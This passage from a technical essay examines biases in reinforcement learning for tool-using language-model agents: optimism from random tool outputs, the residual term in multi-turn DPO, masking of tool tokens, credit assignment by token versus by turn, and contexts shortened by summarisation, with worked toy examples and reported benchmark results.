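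Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[ exp(V(s′)) ].

One very good outcome can dominate this average even if it is unlikely. Assuming success changes the probabilities of outside events as well as those of actions. On the modified tree, it raises the probability of the tool's good result after B to 0.982, although the tool actually succeeds only half the time. Levine describes the result as an agent that assumes it can influence the dynamics, subject to a penalty.

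A smaller β lowers the penalty, so the optimism grows. If the tool succeeds only 1% of the time and β is 0.05, the optimistic value of B is 0.77, above A's certain 0.6. The policy then picks B 97% of the time, and the policy's expected reward is about 0.03.

Levine corrects this by holding the outside probabilities at their true values and optimising only the policy. This restores the expected value of the next state, as in the recursion for agents. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) also treats this kind of inference as equivalent to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards randomness in the policy, only when the dynamics are deterministic.

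Filtering can introduce the same optimism into training. In ordinary text generation, keeping each reference response with probability exp((R − 1)/β) gives exact samples from the optimal policy. On the modified tree, this filter favors high-reward episodes whether the reward came from a good decision or from luck, so 71.6% of the kept episodes start with B. A model fine-tuned on them learns to pick B too often.

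### The residual in DPO

Random outside text stops the values of intermediate prefixes from cancelling in the derivation of DPO. Xiong and colleagues show what remains:

R = β Σ log( π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s) ) + V_soft(prompt) + Σ ( V_soft(sao) − E[V_soft(sao)] ).

The log-ratios cover only the agent's own messages. The last sum is a residual that measures how lucky the agent was with the outside text. On the modified tree, the optimal policy gives these amounts:

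| Response | Implicit reward | Value of prompt | Residual | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.045 | 0.555 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B, good result | −0.055 | 0.555 | +0.5 | 1 |
| B, bad result | −0.055 | 0.555 | −0.5 | 0 |

When DPO compares two responses, the prompt's value cancels but the residual remains. With probability at least 0.9, the residual's size is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of the values after each output. On the tree, this bound is 2 and the residual's true size is 0.5.

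Xiong and colleagues' multi-turn loss, M-DPO, leaves out both the residual and the tool's tokens. They stress that the loss is valid only if the history determines each observation, which is usually true when a model runs code to solve a math problem. The loss is biased if the outside text comes from a person or another language model.

On the modified tree, the bias is small. If the pairs come from the reference model and annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, B beats A in 59.9% of comparisons after a good result and 35.4% after a bad one, or 47.7% overall. The log-ratios that fit the overall rate give B a probability of 0.407, close to the optimal 0.401.

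The bias grows when annotators are more decisive. If all the rewards and β are ten times larger, the optimal policy is the same, but B wins almost every comparison after a good result and almost none after a bad one. M-DPO then picks B with probability 0.497. It learns mainly from how often B wins and hardly at all from the size of each win or loss.

Including the tool's tokens in the log-ratios does more damage. Xiong and colleagues point out that earlier methods did this by treating the whole transcript as one action. If the reference model gives each result its true probability of 0.5, DPO fits the results as though the model had generated them, and B's probability returns to 0.716.

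For random observations, Xiong and colleagues propose training a value network on the corrected recursion, using it to estimate the residual, and including that estimate in the loss as a margin. With exact values, this gives 0.401 on the tree. They leave the method to future work, and it would be much less simple than DPO.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest that DPO on complete trajectories could teach web-browsing agents to explore optimally. But their derivation assumes that each token fully determines the next prefix, so it doesn't cover a website whose contents change or a user who might reply in several ways.

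Xiong and colleagues used a code interpreter in their experiments. Over several rounds of collecting new pairs and training on them, a fine-tuned Gemma 1.1 7B model gained 6.4 points on GSM8K, reaching 83.9%, and 5.1 points on MATH, reaching 51.2%. Gemma 2 9B started higher and gained less, 2.2 points on GSM8K (to 86.3%) and 3.5 on MATH (to 54.5%). These results support the method for tools with repeatable output, but they don't measure the bias from random replies.

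### Masking outside tokens

Policy-gradient methods also have to leave the tool's tokens out of the loss, because the environment's probabilities contribute nothing to the gradient. Running the model over the whole transcript produces the model's own probabilities for the tool's tokens. If the loss includes them, training makes the model better at predicting the tool outputs that came with high rewards.

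Programs exclude outside tokens from the loss with a mask, a list that has a 1 for each token the model wrote and a 0 for each token it didn't. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends building the mask as the transcript grows and checking that it has the right length and contains at least one 1. *R1-Searcher* (2025) masks retrieved documents throughout its loss, including the KL term. Without the mask, that term would penalize the model for text it didn't write.

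Experiments generally favour masking, though the size of the benefit varies. *Search-R1* (2025) reports steadier training and better results with a mask for Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), a 3B Llama model averaged 36.07 on seven question-answering tests with a mask and 34.53 without one. The mask raised its score on five of the tests and left it unchanged on the other two. The effect was far larger in *Tool-Star* (2025), where the reward of a 3B model using both search and Python collapsed to −1 after the researchers removed the mask. The paper contrasts this with an earlier single-tool result and suggests that feedback from several tools makes training less stable.

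Removing a mathematical error can't be the only benefit of masking search results. In *SSRL* (2025), the model writes its own search results instead of calling a search engine, so these tokens are its actions and an exact policy gradient would include them. Masking them still improved performance, perhaps because it removed noise from long passages that had little to do with the quality of the answer.

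### Credit for tokens and turns

A mask removes the tool's tokens from the loss, but randomness in the tool's output still affects the reward. PPO therefore loses one of the benefits of deterministic transitions. In *VETTA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compute generalised advantages over the agent's tokens and skip the observations in between. The TD error for the last token of a message is then the value after the tool's output minus the value before that token. Even with a perfect critic, B on the modified tree gets an advantage estimate of +0.45 after a good result and −0.55 after a bad one. These average to the correct −0.05, but each estimate mostly reflects the randomness of the tool's output.

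A critic could remove this noise by also valuing the prefix between the call and the result. B is worth 0.5 there, so its advantage over the prompt's 0.55 is exactly −0.05. The later jump to 1 or 0 comes from the tool, so no token should get credit for it.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, instead treat each complete message as one action and estimate values only where the agent is about to reply. They argue that estimating values is harder for a token-level critic because some transitions add one token and others add a block of outside text, which pushes the critic's predictions towards an average. This argument is suggestive at best, since the critic's input includes the transcript, which shows whether a result has just arrived.

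Discounting is a clearer problem for token-level credit. *Reinforcing LLM Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (Wen, Wan and colleagues, 2024) shows that discounting every token changes the problem the agent solves, because it penalises long actions. Their method discounts only between actions, which makes the token-level and action-level optima match.

In a simulated cooking task, lowering the discount factor within actions from 0.95 to 0.5 made performance fall further behind this method's. Removing the discount between actions also hurt performance. An undiscounted reward is the same however many turns the agent takes, so it gives the agent no reason to finish quickly.

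VETTA follows the same pattern, with no discount between tokens and a factor of 0.95 between turns. It combines the two kinds of credit by adding a token-level correction to the advantage of each message:

A = A_turn + α ( A_token − average A_token in the message ).

The correction averages to zero, so it changes how a message's tokens share the credit without changing their average. These are the success rates on a box-pushing puzzle, Sokoban, and a set of text-based science tasks, ScienceWorld:

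| Method | Sokoban, final reward | Sokoban, frequent rewards | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7% | 60.9% | 38.1% |
| PPO, token-level | 35.4% | 29.2% | 40.6% |
| Turn-PPO | 78.1% | 78.7% | 50.7% |
| VETTA | 84.9% | 80.7% | 52.2% |

Turn-level values helped a great deal in these tests. But the Sokoban figures average three rounds of sampling from each trained model, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. VETTA also used a critic with only two transformer layers, while PPO and Turn-PPO used full-sized ones.

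An experiment on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, complicates the comparison. When Chen and colleagues trained one critic to predict both token-level and turn-level values, the agent succeeded 67.4% of the time with token-level credit and 59.8% with turn-level credit. When the critic learned only the kind of value the agent used, success fell to 44.8% with token-level credit and rose to 68.0% with turn-level credit. The weakness of token-level credit may therefore lie in how the critic learns its values. Adding the token-level and turn-level advantages directly gave a success rate of 55.0%, and VETTA's centred version gave 72.8%.

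Rewards can also arrive during an episode. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) puts a reward for each intermediate turn on that turn's last token, and generalised advantage estimation passes it back to earlier tokens.

### Repeatable tools, random replies and shortened contexts

A calculator, a human user and a program that deletes old messages each break different parts of the original model:

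| Property | Repeatable tool | Random tool or person | Shortened context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next state known in advance | Only after an identical call | No | Only with a fixed shortening rule |
| Values cancel along a response | Yes | No, luck leaves a residual | Not in general |
| Only one path to each state | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exact probabilities for the model's tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes, given the text it saw |
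| Restart from a stored prefix | Yes, if the tool's state can be restored | Yes, but the next reply may differ | Only with the full record |

A repeatable tool is deterministic, but the model still can't predict its output, which may be why the model calls the tool. Suppose the tool on the tree always succeeds for half the prompts and always fails for the rest. The optimal probability of B is 0.832 for the first half and 0.083 for the second. A model that can't distinguish the prompts must use one probability for all of them, and the best is again 0.401. M-DPO would give 0.407, as it did with a random tool. The M-DPO residual is zero only for the policy that is optimal for each prompt separately, which this model can't represent.

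Restarting from the middle of an episode requires more than the text. If a code interpreter keeps variables in memory, feeding the transcript back into the model doesn't restore them. The program has to save the interpreter's state or rerun the earlier code. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone by restarting.

A random tool can reply differently after each restart. If the reply depends only on the transcript, averaging the final rewards still gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's value. Two independent replies to the same call also solve the double-sampling problem in squared Bellman errors. Restarts don't work as well with a person, who will remember having already answered the question. A language model can play the user or the tool instead, but the values are then correct only for that simulator. Simulation can be much cheaper. *ZeroSearch* puts the cost of about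 64,000 queries at $586.70 with Google and $17.70 with a 3B model simulating the search engine.

Long-running agents often drop or summarise old messages to fit the model's input limit, so two different histories can leave the same visible text. The histories can safely share a value if their futures are the same, and sharing it saves work. Otherwise, the visible text is no longer a proper state.

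Suppose a model chooses A or B, and a program then deletes that choice from its context. The model next chooses C or D. The reward is 1 for A followed by C or B followed by D, and 0 otherwise. The reference model makes both choices at random, and β is 0.25. With the full history, the model can match its second choice to its first, and the prompt's value is 0.831. Without that history, the model has to settle on one combination in advance, such as A and C, and the best achievable score is about 0.663.

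The value of the shortened context depends on the model's policy for the first choice. It is 0.5 if the model chooses A and B equally often, but 0.811 under the best policy, which chooses A 98% of the time. Working back from the end therefore fails, because the second choice has no fixed value until the first choice has a policy. Levine notes that his framework allows policies that use only part of the state, but the simple recursion assumes that they can use all of it.

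Training programs also have to score each token with the context the model had when it generated that token. In ordinary text generation, one pass over the finished response gives every probability. If the agent's context changes between turns, each turn needs its own input, as in VETTA, which pairs every message with the history the model saw at that turn. Scoring the full transcript in one pass would give the probabilities under a policy that conditions on all earlier text, rather than under the policy that generated the transcript.
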